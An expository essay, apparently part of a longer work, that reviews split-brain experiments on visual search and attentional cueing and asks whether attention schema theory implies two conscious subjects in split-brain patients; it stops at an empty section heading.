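# Split-brain attention experiments and the number of subjects under attention schema theory

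## Split brains, attention and the attention schema

Split-brain surgery cuts the corpus callosum, the largest tract of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Surgeons use it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading when drugs have failed. Most patients then behave normally in daily life and say they feel unchanged. In laboratory tests, though, they can often act on something they have seen without being able to name it, as if information in one hemisphere no longer reached the other. Since the 1960s, these results have prompted debate about whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two.

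Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientists Michael Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed in 2011, offers one way to count the subjects in a split-brain patient. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and people describe themselves as aware because of what that model contains. Some experiments suggest that split-brain surgery divides a patient's attention. If it does, it may also leave the patient with two models, and two models may make two subjects. Researchers ran most of those experiments before 2011, on a handful of patients and for other reasons, so applying the theory to them means reinterpreting them after the fact.

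### The operation and the classic test

In some split-brain patients, surgeons cut all the commissures, the fibre tracts that join matching structures on the two sides of the brain. In others they cut only the corpus callosum, in a total or partial callosotomy. Some patients fall in between, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about how many subjects there are in a split-brain patient. The brain-imaging study *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that patients who lose the rear of the callosum usually show a disconnection syndrome, in which information fails to cross between the hemispheres, while those who lose only the front usually show it only on specific tests, if at all.

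A person may need only a small part of the corpus callosum for the hemispheres to share information. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three people with complete cuts and one man, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the splenium, the rearmost part. They expected BT to share visual information between the hemispheres but to fail the touch and language tests. He passed every test. However, he is a single case, and he was tested some six years after his operation. Other patients with only a splenium left, tested within months of surgery, had shown selective failures. The label "split-brain" is therefore not very informative unless one also knows how much the surgeon cut and how long the brain has had to adapt.

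Even a complete callosotomy leaves some connections between the hemispheres. All four of these patients kept three smaller commissures (the anterior, posterior and hippocampal), and no version of the surgery cuts the structures below the cortex. One of these structures, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such structures may support attention across the whole visual field. Bekir and colleagues are more sceptical of the subcortical pathways, since their three complete cases had those pathways intact and still showed the disconnection syndrome. But their patients were tested on naming, matching and copying, and a pathway that carries too little information to identify an object might still carry enough to direct attention.

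To test one hemisphere at a time, an experimenter has to get a stimulus into it alone. Whatever lies to the right of the point of gaze goes first to the left hemisphere, and whatever lies to the left goes first to the right hemisphere, even if one eye is covered. In earlier experiments on cats and monkeys, Roger Sperry's laboratory had also cut the optic chiasm, where fibres from the two eyes cross, so that each eye fed only the hemisphere on its own side. The human operation spares the chiasm, so Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's graduate student, had patients keep their eyes still while he showed a stimulus to one side for about 250 milliseconds (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study*). The flash had to be short because a glance towards the stimulus would have brought it into the other half of the visual field, or hemifield, and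 so to the other hemisphere.

The hemispheres also control different responses. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, although both have some control over each upper arm.

The classic result follows from these facts. The patient can name a picture or word that appears on the right. When it appears on the left, the patient cannot name it and may deny that anything was there, yet the left hand can pick out the matching object or draw it. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and could not explain why. In another demonstration, "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog" and the left hand draws a fire, so neither response combines the words into "hot dog". Touch works the same way, in that a blindfolded patient can name an object in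 the right hand but not one in the left.

Bekir and colleagues found this pattern again with simple bedside tests. An experimenter held up one to five fingers at the edge of the patient's vision while the patient looked at the experimenter's nose. One patient with a complete cut gave the correct number on 4 of 5 trials on the right and 2 of 5 on the left. Another did so on 3 of 3 trials on the right and 0 of 3 on the left. These counts are tiny, but a touch test on one of the two, a woman called TJ, gave firmer evidence. When the experimenter touched one of her fingers and she had to show the spot with the thumb of the same hand, she was correct 26 times out of 26. When she had to show the matching spot on the other hand, she was correct 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing. Yet when the experimenters put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted that she felt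 nothing there.

The classic split-brain result is narrower than textbooks often suggest. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and indicate where it was, with either hand or even in speech. A patient who said he "saw nothing" on the left may have meant that he could not tell what it was. These tests are also often described as the left hemisphere talking while the right hemisphere draws, which already assumes two agents. The tests show which information is available for which response, but researchers still dispute how much unity remains.

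### Three things called attention

A system attends when it gives some signals more processing than others. Psychologists study several abilities under the name "attention", and there is no reason to assume that cutting the corpus callosum affects them all in the same way.

Visual search means looking for a target among other items in a display, such as one odd shape among similar ones. The standard measure is the search slope, the increase in response time for each added item.

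Voluntary orienting is deliberately directing attention to a place, often without moving the eyes, because a cue predicts that a target will appear there. If people respond faster to targets there than elsewhere, their attention moved before the target appeared.

Resource allocation concerns how much processing is available and what gets it. Because nobody observes a resource directly, experimenters infer a shared limit when making one task harder worsens performance on another.

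Split-brain patients may have some kinds of attention divided between the hemispheres and others shared, much as two programs on one computer can search separate files at the same time while competing for the same memory and sharing one cursor. In the survey by de Haan and colleagues, visual search seems to run independently in each hemisphere, while cueing and the attentional blink (people's tendency to miss a second target that comes soon after a first) look integrated across the two. The reviewers list the reason for this difference among the field's open problems. The claim that the surgery divides attention is too vague to be true or false unless one specifies the kind of attention.

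### Attention schema theory

Graziano uses "attention" for a physical process. He favours an account in which signals in the brain compete by inhibiting one another. *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, by Graziano and Webb, takes this account from earlier work in neuroscience. At any moment one or a few signals grow stronger, suppress the rest, and gain more influence over memory and the choice of response. Other signals can bias the competition, either from outside, as when a sudden movement catches the eye, or from within, as when a person decides to watch a door. This notion of attention is broader than any one of the three laboratory measures, and includes attention to sounds, memories and thoughts as well as to places.

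*Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) develops the theory through an analogy with the arm. The brain has a model of the arm, called the arm schema, which covers the arm's shape, joints and inertia, and how it will move in response to a given command. The model leaves out muscle attachments, the shape of the bones, and the proteins that make muscle contract, because the brain doesn't need these details to control the arm. A person does not choose to build the model and cannot switch it off. It usually matches the arm closely, but it can be wrong. After an amputation, for example, it may persist as a phantom limb.

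Some of the information in the arm schema reaches the systems for thinking, and some of that reaches speech, so a person with closed eyes can correctly say that her arm is in the air. Detail is lost at each step from the arm to the schema, then to thought, and then to speech.

The flow of blood through the brain is just as real as the arm, and it changes constantly, but as far as anyone knows the brain has no model of it available to thought. So people cannot tell by introspection how their blood is flowing. They can know about or report something inside their head only if the brain has information that represents it.

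Graziano then applies this to attention. In control engineering, a system controls something better if it has a model of it. The brain has to control attention, so it should have a model of attention, called the attention schema. This is separate from the brain's model of whatever the person is attending to. If someone attends to a hamburger, the visual system models the hamburger, while the schema models the person's attention to it: whether something outside drew it or the person directed it, how wide and intense it is, how fast it can move, and how it is likely to affect memory and decisions.

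Like the brain's model of the arm, the attention schema leaves out the machinery, in this case neurons and competing signals. It is a rough sketch of something inside a person, with no obvious physical parts, that takes hold of things and makes it possible to react to them. Graziano's central claim is that people are describing this when they say they are aware of something.

Graziano and Webb use a thought experiment to show what models of an object, the self and attention each contribute. They imagine a robot with a camera, a model of an apple in front of it, and a language system that can search its models for answers. If asked what is there, the robot can reply that there is an apple. If asked whether it is aware of the apple, it finds no answer, because its models contain nothing about awareness or a "you". Adding a model of the robot itself, with its body and history, lets it describe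 both itself and the apple, but it still has no information about how the two are related. Adding a model of its attention to the apple supplies that relation, described as a kind of mental possession that is inside the robot and has no weight or colour. The robot now reports a subjective experience of the apple. It also denies that it is just reading out its models, because they contain no information about being models. Graziano and Webb add that, in principle, the right information would make a machine insist that it was a cosmic squirrel.

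Three models contribute to the report "I am aware of X". Graziano writes that the attention schema supplies "am aware of", while other models supply the "I" and the X. On this theory, then, a subject is whatever the models together represent as the one who is aware.

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) argues that attention is what the brain is describing when people talk about consciousness, because it meets three conditions. It can affect neurons physically, without which the brain could form no model of it. It resembles consciousness as people describe it, at least in outline. And it changes when their reports change. The best evidence for the third is inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. Attention and awareness sometimes separate in the laboratory, and Graziano counts this in the theory's favour, because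 a model can fail to match what it models, as a phantom limb shows. This is a fair reply to critics who expect a perfect match, but it is weaker as positive evidence, since we would also expect a close but imperfect match if attention merely helped to cause awareness.

The theory belongs to a family of views called illusionism, which hold that consciousness is not what it seems to be and try to explain why it seems that way. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) distinguish the information processing that the brain really does from the mysterious inner essence that people believe they have. They compare the second to a map of a city, which is useful and depicts something real even though the city is not flat or made of coloured lines. In 2020 Graziano preferred to call awareness a "caricature" of attention, because "illusion" suggests that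 there is nothing there. By 2024 he was calling the theory overtly illusionist, though he still thought "caricature" was the better word.

Many critics object that this account explains why a brain says it is conscious but not why it is conscious. Graziano and Webb answer that "nothing generates awareness"; the brain has information that describes attention, and beliefs and claims based on that information. Graziano also argues that if the brain did produce a feeling beyond its information processing, the feeling would have to change the activity of neurons in exactly the right pattern for anyone to think or talk about it, and no one has proposed how. Even then, people would be describing the model's version of the feeling. This is a strong argument about where reports come from, but it does not prove that experience is nothing more than the reports and the models behind them. A reader who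 thinks there is more will not accept that counting what the models represent is the same as counting subjects.

Attention and the attention schema therefore have different functions. A system with attention but no schema could select the apple, process it deeply and describe it well. But it would lack the information to describe itself as aware of the apple and, if the control argument is right, would also be worse at directing its attention. The split-brain experiments measured attention, so any conclusions about schemas have to be inferred.

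### From divided attention to two subjects

That inference has three links.

1. Separate control. After the operation each hemisphere has its own attention controller, a mechanism that decides where attention goes, and each can work without regard to the other.
2. Separate schemas. A controller needs a model of the attention it controls, so two separate controllers have two attention schemas.
3. Separate subjects. Each schema, together with a model of the self, represents someone as aware, so a patient with two schemas is two subjects.

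De Haan and colleagues define "subject unity" as the condition in which all the experiences in a system belong to one subject, with one first-person perspective. Two subjects would mean two such perspectives in one head, each with its own experiences. This is a stronger conclusion than that the patient's experience has gaps, or that some information stays on one side of the brain.

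## Visual search experiments: two searches at once

The most direct evidence that split-brain surgery divides attention comes from a visual search experiment that Steven Luck, Steven Hillyard, George Mangun and Michael Gazzaniga published in 1989 and followed up in 1994. Split-brain patients looked for one odd item among others. They searched nearly twice as fast when the items were spread across both hemifields as when they were all in one, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half at the same time.

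### The displays and the search slopes

*Interhemispheric integration in visual search* (Shipp, 2011) describes the 1994 experiment. The participants were four patients with total or nearly total callosotomies and a control group of people with intact brains. Each item was a red square joined to a blue one. The target had the colours one way round, and the distractors (all the other items) had them reversed. Neither colour nor shape alone distinguished the target, so people had to check how the colours were arranged, which made the search difficult.

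Each display held 2, 4 or 8 items. Two-sided displays had half the items in each hemifield, and one-sided displays had all of them in either the left or the right hemifield. People pressed a button with the left or right thumb to show which side the target was on.

The patients' search slope was 27.8 milliseconds per item on two-sided displays and 49.2 on one-sided ones. The controls' slopes were 39.4 and 44.7. Going from 2 items to 8 on a two-sided display therefore added about 167 milliseconds to the patients' search time and about 236 to the controls'. On a one-sided display, it added about 295 milliseconds for the patients and about 268 for the controls. The ratio of one-sided to two-sided slope was similar across the four patients, ranging from 1.5 to 2.0.

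The result became well known partly because people with damaged brains rarely outperform people with intact ones. But the patients outperformed the controls only on the slope, meaning that each added item delayed them less. Their responses were still slower overall, even on two-sided displays.

Luck and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in their displays. A one-sided display put the same number of items into half the space, and crowded items are harder to tell apart, so crowding could have steepened the one-sided slopes regardless of how the hemispheres searched. Crowding probably doesn't explain the main result, because the controls saw the same crowded displays and their two slopes differed by only about 5 milliseconds per item, compared with about 21 for the patients.

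Earlier experiments with cues had suggested that split-brain patients have a single focus of voluntary attention. In 1989, Luck and colleagues reconciled this with their search results by concluding that the brain uses one system for visual search and a functionally and anatomically different one for voluntary orienting. On their account, the surgery had divided the attention used in search but not the attention used in voluntary orienting. Later writers do not always distinguish the two. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a recent paper about consciousness, still lists as a general finding that these patients cannot divide their spatial attention.

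### The arithmetic of two scanners

To see why two searches would halve the slope, suppose that a single scanner inspects items one at a time in random order, takes the same time over each, and stops when it reaches the target. With eight items, the target is equally likely to come first, second, and so on up to eighth, so the average number of inspections is (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5. For n items, the average is (n + 1) / 2. If there is no target, the scanner has to inspect all eight items before "absent" is a safe answer.

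If each hemisphere has its own scanner and there are four items on each side, the scanner on the target's side needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 inspections on average. The other scanner finds nothing, but the patient can respond as soon as the first finds the target. With no target, both scanners must finish, which takes four inspections each.

| | 2 items | 4 items | 8 items | Inspections per added item |
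|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner, target present | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Two scanners, target present | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| One scanner, target absent | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Two scanners, target absent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

A second scanner would cut the average number of inspections for eight items from 4.5 to 2.5, a drop of slightly less than half, but it would exactly halve the slope, which is the search time added by each item. The slope also excludes the time people need to see the display, decide and press a button, so it is the better measure for detecting a second scanner.

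The patients' results come close to this prediction. Their two-sided slope was 27.8 milliseconds per item, and half of their one-sided slope is 24.6. The controls look much more like people with one scanner, because their two-sided slope was 39.4, well above half of their one-sided slope (about 22).

Nobody can fill in the bottom two rows of the table from these experiments because, as Shipp notes, the 1994 study reported no trials without a target. Such trials would also have been informative because a patient can say "present" based on what one hemisphere has found, but needs the combined results of both searches to say "absent" correctly.

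### Less competition, one scanner

Shipp suggests that a single scanner could produce the patients' slopes. This explanation builds on guided search, a model in which search has two stages. First, the visual system weighs all the items at once by how closely each resembles the target. Then attention visits them one at a time, starting with the item that has the most weight. Because the weights are noisy, attention often visits a few distractors before it reaches the target.

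During the first stage the items compete, and a target with many competitors ends up with less weight. Shipp argues that most of this competition takes place within a hemisphere, since the circuits that link the cortex with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, hardly cross the midline. In a split-brain patient, the target therefore competes with seven distractors when all eight items are on one side, but with only three when the items are divided evenly between the two sides. With fewer competitors the target gets more weight, so the single scanner checks fewer distractors before reaching it, and the slope is shallower.

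People with intact brains should benefit less, because the corpus callosum gives each hemisphere a weaker copy of what is on its own side. Shipp writes the strength of that copy as T, which runs from 0 (no copy) to 1 (as strong as the original). For a two-sided display of n items, the hemisphere opposite the target then deals with the equivalent of

n × (1 + T) / 2

items. With eight items and T = 1, that is eight, so spreading them out gains nothing. With T = 0.5 it is six. With T = 0, the value one would expect after a complete callosotomy, it is four. Shipp's own estimates for intact brains were 0.42 in the lower half of the visual field and 0.53 in the upper half, though he does not put much trust in the exact numbers. If he is right, callosotomy strengthens an effect that everyone has, and nobody needs to suppose that it creates a second searcher.

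#### A test in intact brains

Shipp tested the idea on six students with a modified version of the task. The items had fixed positions, and one-sided and two-sided displays were equally dense. An eye tracker stopped any trial in which a student looked away from the centre. One trial in five had no target.

When there was a target, the slope was 43 milliseconds per item on two-sided displays and 54 on one-sided ones, a significant difference. When there was no target, the slopes were 156 and 165, and the difference was not significant. If each hemisphere had been running its own scanner, dividing the items between the two sides should have helped in both cases. Guided search predicts help only when there is a target, because only a target can gain weight from having fewer competing items. Without one, the scanner goes through items that all seem about equally unlikely to be the target, so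 it makes little difference which side they are on.

The ratio of the slopes is also evidence of guidance. If a single scanner searched at random, the slope would be twice as steep without a target as with one. The students' slopes were between three and four times as steep without a target, so when a target was present they were reaching it sooner than a random scan would.

This is decent evidence, but there were only six students, and a difference can exist without being statistically significant. In milliseconds, the gap between two-sided and one-sided displays was almost as large without a target (9) as with one (11). The gap without a target looks small only as a proportion of the slopes, which were much steeper in that condition. It also varied widely between students, two of whom were slower on two-sided displays. Shipp's reading is reasonable, but I would not rest the whole case on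 it.

The students' results also show that a ratio near two is not a reliable sign of two scanners. The students had intact brains, yet for targets in the lower visual field, near the horizontal midline, their one-sided slope was 2.61 times their two-sided slope, a higher ratio than any of the four patients had. Crowding probably inflated this ratio, since targets there had close neighbours on one-sided displays.

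#### A patient with half a cut

This leaves open whether the patients' second stage is still unified. The surgery could have split it too, giving each hemisphere its own scanner after all. The best clue comes from MD, a patient whom Afraz and colleagues tested in 2003. MD had lost only the rear part of the corpus callosum, so the visual areas at the back of the brain were largely disconnected from each other, but the frontal areas could still communicate.

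MD searched a two-sided display about as quickly as a one-sided display with half as many items, which the controls could not do. Distractors on the side opposite the target barely slowed MD. In a second task, MD already knew where the target would be, close to the vertical midline, and had to identify it among neighbours that extended into the other hemifield. The neighbours across the midline interfered as much for MD as for the controls.

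Shipp attributes the difference to where selection happens. In the search task, the visual areas had to guide attention to the target, and in MD these areas were separate. In the second task, MD could use knowledge of the location to direct attention, through frontal areas that were still connected. If so, a brain can search as though it were divided while one connected system controls where attention goes. MD is a single patient, though, and the experimenters used only one display size for each condition, so they could not measure a slope.

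Searches without a target would be a better test. In patients with complete callosotomies, two scanners should halve the slope on those trials, just as in the table, while one scanner with two separate first stages should leave it roughly unchanged. For now, the two-scanner account predicts the patients' slopes more precisely, but guided search fits both the patients and the students without assuming that surgery creates anything new. The patients' general slowness is weak evidence for choosing between them. Shipp takes it as a sign that the surgery damaged a shared second stage, but people who have had severe epilepsy and brain surgery may respond slowly for many other reasons.

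### A strategy that only the left hemisphere could use

Even if there are two searches, they may differ in what they can do. Kingstone and colleagues, in *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* (1995), tested whether three patients could confine their search to a relevant subset of the items. Someone who knows that the target is red, for example, can save time by ignoring everything green. The patients could do this with the left hemisphere but not with the right, whereas the controls could do it in both hemifields.

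The right hemisphere was not simply worse at searching. It failed to use the subset even when it was the faster of the two. Kingstone and colleagues concluded that the left hemisphere specialises in strategic attention, as it does in language, and that in an intact brain the right hemisphere relies on the corpus callosum for this kind of search. (They also describe the earlier patients as searching twice as fast as normal observers. The 1994 slopes make it about 1.4 times. The factor close to two is between the patients' own one-sided and two-sided displays.)

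The word "guided" has two meanings here. For Kingstone and colleagues, it means following a strategy about which items are worth checking. In Shipp's model, it means that items resembling the target get more weight, which may need no strategy. The right hemisphere could lack the first ability and keep the second. If it lacked both, Shipp's explanation would have difficulty accounting for targets on the left, because having fewer competing items would help little if the target got no extra weight.

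This result gives evidence both for and against inferring two subjects from divided attention. It suggests that some control of search is separate after the operation, since a fully shared controller ought to have applied the same strategy on both sides. But it also suggests that the right hemisphere's search runs with much less control. A hemisphere that works quickly through whatever is in front of it, without a plan, is a weaker candidate for having its own attention schema. With three patients, it is hard to know how general the asymmetry is.

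### Independent hemifields in intact brains

A more basic difficulty is that people with intact brains also show independent selection in the two hemifields, at least in some tasks. The best-known example is a tracking task, in which a person watches several identical objects move around and keeps track of a few of them. In 2005 George Alvarez and Patrick Cavanagh found that people could track twice as many targets when the targets were divided between the hemifields as when they were all in one.

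*Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* describes their design. The display had four quadrants, and the experimenters used two at a time, with the same number of objects in each. People tracked four targets better when two were on the left and two on the right than when all four were on the same side, two above the point of gaze and two below. The two conditions differed only in whether the quadrants belonged to the same hemifield.

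People with intact brains gained less from two-sided search displays than split-brain patients did. The ratio between their slopes was only 1.13 for Luck's controls and 1.25 for Shipp's students. Shipp suggests that in many of the tasks that show a strong two-sided advantage, people know in advance which places to attend to and may learn to keep a separate focus on each side. In search the target could be anywhere, so a single focus that goes where the visual system guides it may be the default.

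Some researchers had predicted that tracking on the two sides would no longer be independent if people also had to remember which object was which. Hudson, Howe and Little (2012), in *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, found that the independence weakened but did not disappear. Even when people did not have to remember identities, tracking on one side was not completely independent of tracking on the other. The two hemispheres may also track differently. According to *Location- and Object-Based Representational Mechanisms Account for Bilateral Field Advantage*, the left tracks objects and the right tracks locations.

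If each independent process of selection belongs to its own subject, then a person with an intact brain is two subjects, or something close to it, while tracking dots. The same person is one subject while looking for a red and blue square. Some researchers have also proposed that the limits on attention follow the quadrants of the visual field, in which case the rule might give four subjects. It is hard to believe that the number of subjects in a person changes with the task.

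A defender of the rule could argue that independence in intact brains is only partial, and that the corpus callosum soon combines the results, but restricting the rule to complete independence would probably exclude split-brain patients too. De Haan and colleagues conclude that perception is more divided than response in these patients. The patients' performance depends heavily on which hemifield a stimulus appears in, and much less, if at all, on whether they answer with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. Whatever the surgery separates early on therefore seems to be combined again before the patient responds.

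A better version of the rule would require separate controllers as well as separate selection. It would then not count two subjects in everyone who can track four dots. It would also make the search experiments much weaker evidence for two subjects in the patients, because a single controller choosing between the results of two separate competitions could produce the same slopes.

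## Cueing experiments: one focus of attention or two

One controller could produce two searches, so the search experiments cannot show how many controllers a split-brain patient has. Cueing experiments come closer to showing this, because a cue gives the patient a reason to move attention to a particular place, and researchers can then check whether it went there. These experiments were designed to measure voluntary orienting, the kind of attention that matters most for attention schema theory, since a person who follows a cue is controlling attention on purpose. In the 1980s, researchers concluded that split-brain patients have a single focus of attention, but in 2000 another group found that most of their patients could attend to the left and the right at once.

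The method comes from the psychologist Michael Posner. A person looks at a central point while a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, then responds to the target as fast as possible. The target appears in the indicated place if the cue is valid and somewhere else if it is invalid. A neutral cue signals that a target is coming but not where. People respond faster after a valid cue than after a neutral one, and slower after an invalid one, even if they keep their eyes still.

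### Cues that work across the midline

Split-brain patients can walk, run and avoid obstacles, and one of them rode a motorcycle. In *Dissociation of Spatial Information for Stimulus Localization and the Control of Attention*, Holtzman, Sidtis and colleagues (1981) treated this as a puzzle. Patients should be in constant conflict with themselves if their hemispheres compete to control the body, or ignore half of the world if one hemisphere dominates. Experimenters can produce either state in the laboratory, but neither is normal in daily life. The researchers suspected that the hemispheres still share the information that directs attention, but not the information needed to identify or compare what is on each side.

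Two patients, P.S. and J.W., took part in the experiment. Each had a completely cut corpus callosum but still had the anterior commissure. The patient looked at a dot between two grids of nine cells. An X appeared in one cell for 150 milliseconds, and a digit followed 1.5 seconds later, also for 150 milliseconds. The patient pressed one key if the digit was odd and another if it was even.

In some blocks of trials, a valid cue appeared in the same cell as the digit. In others, it appeared in the same position in the opposite grid, so an X in the top left cell of the left grid meant the digit would probably appear in the top left cell of the right grid. To benefit from this cue, the patient had to use information that went to one hemisphere to prepare for a digit that went to the other. The cue was valid on 59 per cent of trials, invalid on 12 per cent and neutral on 29 per cent.

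The researchers chose the same relative position rather than the mirror image because earlier work had shown that a stimulus on one side can make things easier to detect at the mirror-image point on the other side. That effect could have been mistaken for voluntary orienting.

Each patient completed 272 trials. Valid cues sped up their responses and invalid cues slowed them, and cues in the opposite grid worked about as well as cues in the same grid. Invalid cues in the opposite grid slowed responses even though they indicated the correct side and only the wrong cell, so the patients had not simply moved their attention to the other side as a whole. J.W. averaged 1.26 seconds after a valid cue from the opposite grid, but 1.64 seconds when the digit appeared in a cell next to the expected one. P.S. averaged 1.29 and 1.45 seconds.

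The evidence for such precise targeting is weak. Each patient had only seven "next cell" trials. When the digit appeared further from the expected cell, P.S. took 1.29 seconds, the same as after a valid cue, though he should have been slower if his attention was on the expected cell. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that chance, the small samples and his weaker response to cues in general may explain this result.

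A second experiment used the same grids and timing. Two Xs appeared one after the other, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether they were in the same relative position. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Patient | Both Xs in one hemifield | One X in each hemifield |
|---|---|---|
| P.S. | 83% correct | 64% correct |
| J.W. | 93% correct | 56% correct |

People with intact brains do almost perfectly in both conditions. J.W. was no better than chance when the Xs were on opposite sides, and he did no better when the positions were far apart. P.S. was slightly better than chance. He had some language in both hemispheres and could transfer some verbal information between them, which may have helped. But he made too many mistakes for this to explain why cues across the midline worked as well for him as cues on one side.

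The position of an X on one side could direct a patient's attention on the other, although the patient could not reliably compare the two positions. Eye movements show a similar difference. *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) reviews experiments in which one of four points lit up on one side, and split-brain patients could easily look at the corresponding point on the other. When the experimenters used shapes instead of points, patients could look at the matching shape only when both shapes were in the same hemifield. It seems that rough information about location crosses between the hemispheres but information about shape does not.

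Holtzman and colleagues could not tell whether this information crosses through the anterior commissure or through the superior colliculus and its connections with the cortex. The second route now looks more likely, because patients without an anterior commissure can also share rough information about place. However, the midbrain alone does not seem to be enough. B.H., a woman who had lost part of her right visual cortex, could not move her eyes accurately to targets in her blind left hemifield, even though her midbrain was intact.

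None of this proves that there is only one focus of attention, because two controllers could receive the same rough location information and each use it to direct its own focus. To tell whether there is one focus or two, an experimenter has to give the two hemispheres different instructions at the same time.

### Arrows that point in opposite directions

Holtzman, Bruce Volpe and Gazzaniga published such a test in 1984. J.W. looked at a dot with a box on each side. An arrow appeared in each hemifield, and 1.5 seconds later a digit appeared in one of the boxes. Again he had to say whether the digit was odd or even. On "focused" trials both arrows pointed to the box where the digit would appear, and on "divided" trials they pointed in opposite directions. On invalid trials both arrows pointed to the wrong box, and on neutral trials two Xs replaced the arrows.

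The divided trials matter most because they can distinguish one focus of attention from two. A person with a single focus learns nothing useful from two arrows that point in opposite directions, so divided cues should be no better than neutral ones. If each hemisphere has its own controller and follows the arrow it receives, the right hemisphere prepares for a digit on the left while the left hemisphere prepares for one on the right. The hemisphere that receives the digit is then ready wherever the digit appears, so divided cues should help as much as focused ones.

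J.W.'s times on divided trials were closest to those on neutral trials. Gazzaniga concluded that split-brain patients, like everyone else, cannot prepare for events in two separate places, and that their attention is "unifocal". If he is right, the inference from a split brain to two attention schemas fails at its first step, at least for voluntary orienting.

Arguin, Lassonde and colleagues (2000), in *Divided visuo-spatial attention systems with total and anterior callosotomy*, got the opposite result with a very similar design. They also showed an arrow on each side, but the target followed after only 500 milliseconds, and participants simply responded as soon as they saw it. Most patients responded as fast after divided cues as after focused ones, and faster in both cases than after neutral cues. People with intact brains gained from focused cues but not from divided ones. Arguin and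 colleagues concluded that each hemisphere controls its own spatial attention.

| | 1984 test | Arguin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | J.W., total callosotomy | A group with total or anterior callosotomy |
| Response to target | Odd or even? | Respond when it appears |
| Time from cue to target | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Neutral cue | Two Xs | Equal signs |
| Divided cues in patients | Close to neutral | As good as focused cues for most |
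| Divided cues in intact people | No test in Gazzaniga's review | No better than neutral |

Arguin and colleagues provide better evidence about split-brain patients as a group, because they tested more than one patient and compared them with people whose brains were intact. The intact group is especially useful because it shows that the arrows and the task alone did not let people attend to two places. Still, their result does not simply overturn the earlier one, because the two tests differed in at least three ways that could matter.

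### Why the results might differ

The difference in timing is probably the most interesting explanation. Attention can shift reflexively or voluntarily, and reflexive shifts tend to come quickly and then fade. Arguin's patients may still have been showing a reflex in each hemisphere half a second after the arrows appeared, while J.W. may have been relying on voluntary control alone after a second and a half. If so, both findings were correct, but only the 1984 test measured voluntary orienting.

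Studies of gaze support the idea that the hemispheres can have separate reflexes. People tend to look where someone else is looking. *Reflexive Joint Attention Depends on Lateralized Cortical Connections* (Kingstone, Friesen and Gazzaniga, 2000) found that a simple drawing of a face shifts attention in the direction of its gaze, even when the gaze doesn't predict anything. In two split-brain patients, only one hemisphere produced this shift. Eyes alone were enough to cause it, and turning the face upside down could suppress it. The researchers think the reflex depends on connections, within one hemisphere, between an area that processes upright faces and gaze and an area that directs attention in space. If the reflex is confined to one hemisphere, cutting the corpus callosum must divide at least part of the system that orients attention.

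Ristic, Friesen and Kingstone (2002), in *Are eyes special?*, found that nonpredictive arrows produced reflexive shifts of attention in both hemispheres of a split-brain patient, whereas gaze had done so only in the hemisphere that processes faces. This supports the timing explanation, since Arguin and colleagues used arrows. If each arrow set off a reflex in the hemisphere that received it, divided cues would have helped even if the patients had only one system for voluntary orienting.

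However, people with intact brains saw the same arrows and gained nothing when the arrows pointed in opposite directions. Explaining the patients' results by reflexes therefore needs the extra assumption, which is plausible, that two opposite reflexes cancel out when the corpus callosum is intact. Also, the arrows in Arguin's experiment did predict the target, so the patients had a reason to use them on purpose.

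Alternatively, the hemispheres might begin to orient separately and then, after another second, settle on one place through their remaining connections. Both explanations predict that divided cues help at first and stop helping later. An experimenter could distinguish them by replacing the arrows with colours that stand for left and right, since an arbitrary colour should not produce a reflex. If divided colour cues also helped after half a second, the patients would have two voluntary controllers of attention, at least briefly.

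The tasks differed as well. Responding to any target requires a patient only to detect that something has appeared, which split-brain patients can do across the whole visual field. Classifying a digit requires the patient to identify it and choose between two keys. Expecting a target on one side might make a hemisphere quicker to trigger a response without improving how it processes what appears there. If so, Arguin's patients had two separate states of readiness to respond, which is a real division but not two foci of attention. Alternatively, the patients might be able to divide their attention for an easy task but not a demanding one, because the harder judgement draws on something the hemispheres share.

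It is also possible that J.W. was unusual, which results from one patient cannot rule out. Only "a majority" of Arguin's patients gained from divided cues, so presumably some did not, and J.W. might have been like them.

Most of the patients with anterior callosotomy could attend to two places at once, even though surgeons had left the rear of their corpus callosum intact and such patients usually show few signs of disconnection. This suggests that the front of the corpus callosum normally keeps voluntary attention unified. MD, the patient in the search experiments whose frontal areas were still connected, fits this pattern. The result also matters for counting subjects, since few people would say that an anterior callosotomy creates a second one.

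The obvious next experiment would test the same patients on both tasks at both intervals. If only the interval mattered, divided cues would help in both tasks at 500 milliseconds but in neither at 1.5 seconds. If only the task mattered, they would help with detection at both intervals but not with judging whether digits were odd or even. If neither mattered, the original results probably differed because the patients did. Split-brain operations are now rare, so it may be hard to find enough patients.

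### When the cue is misleading

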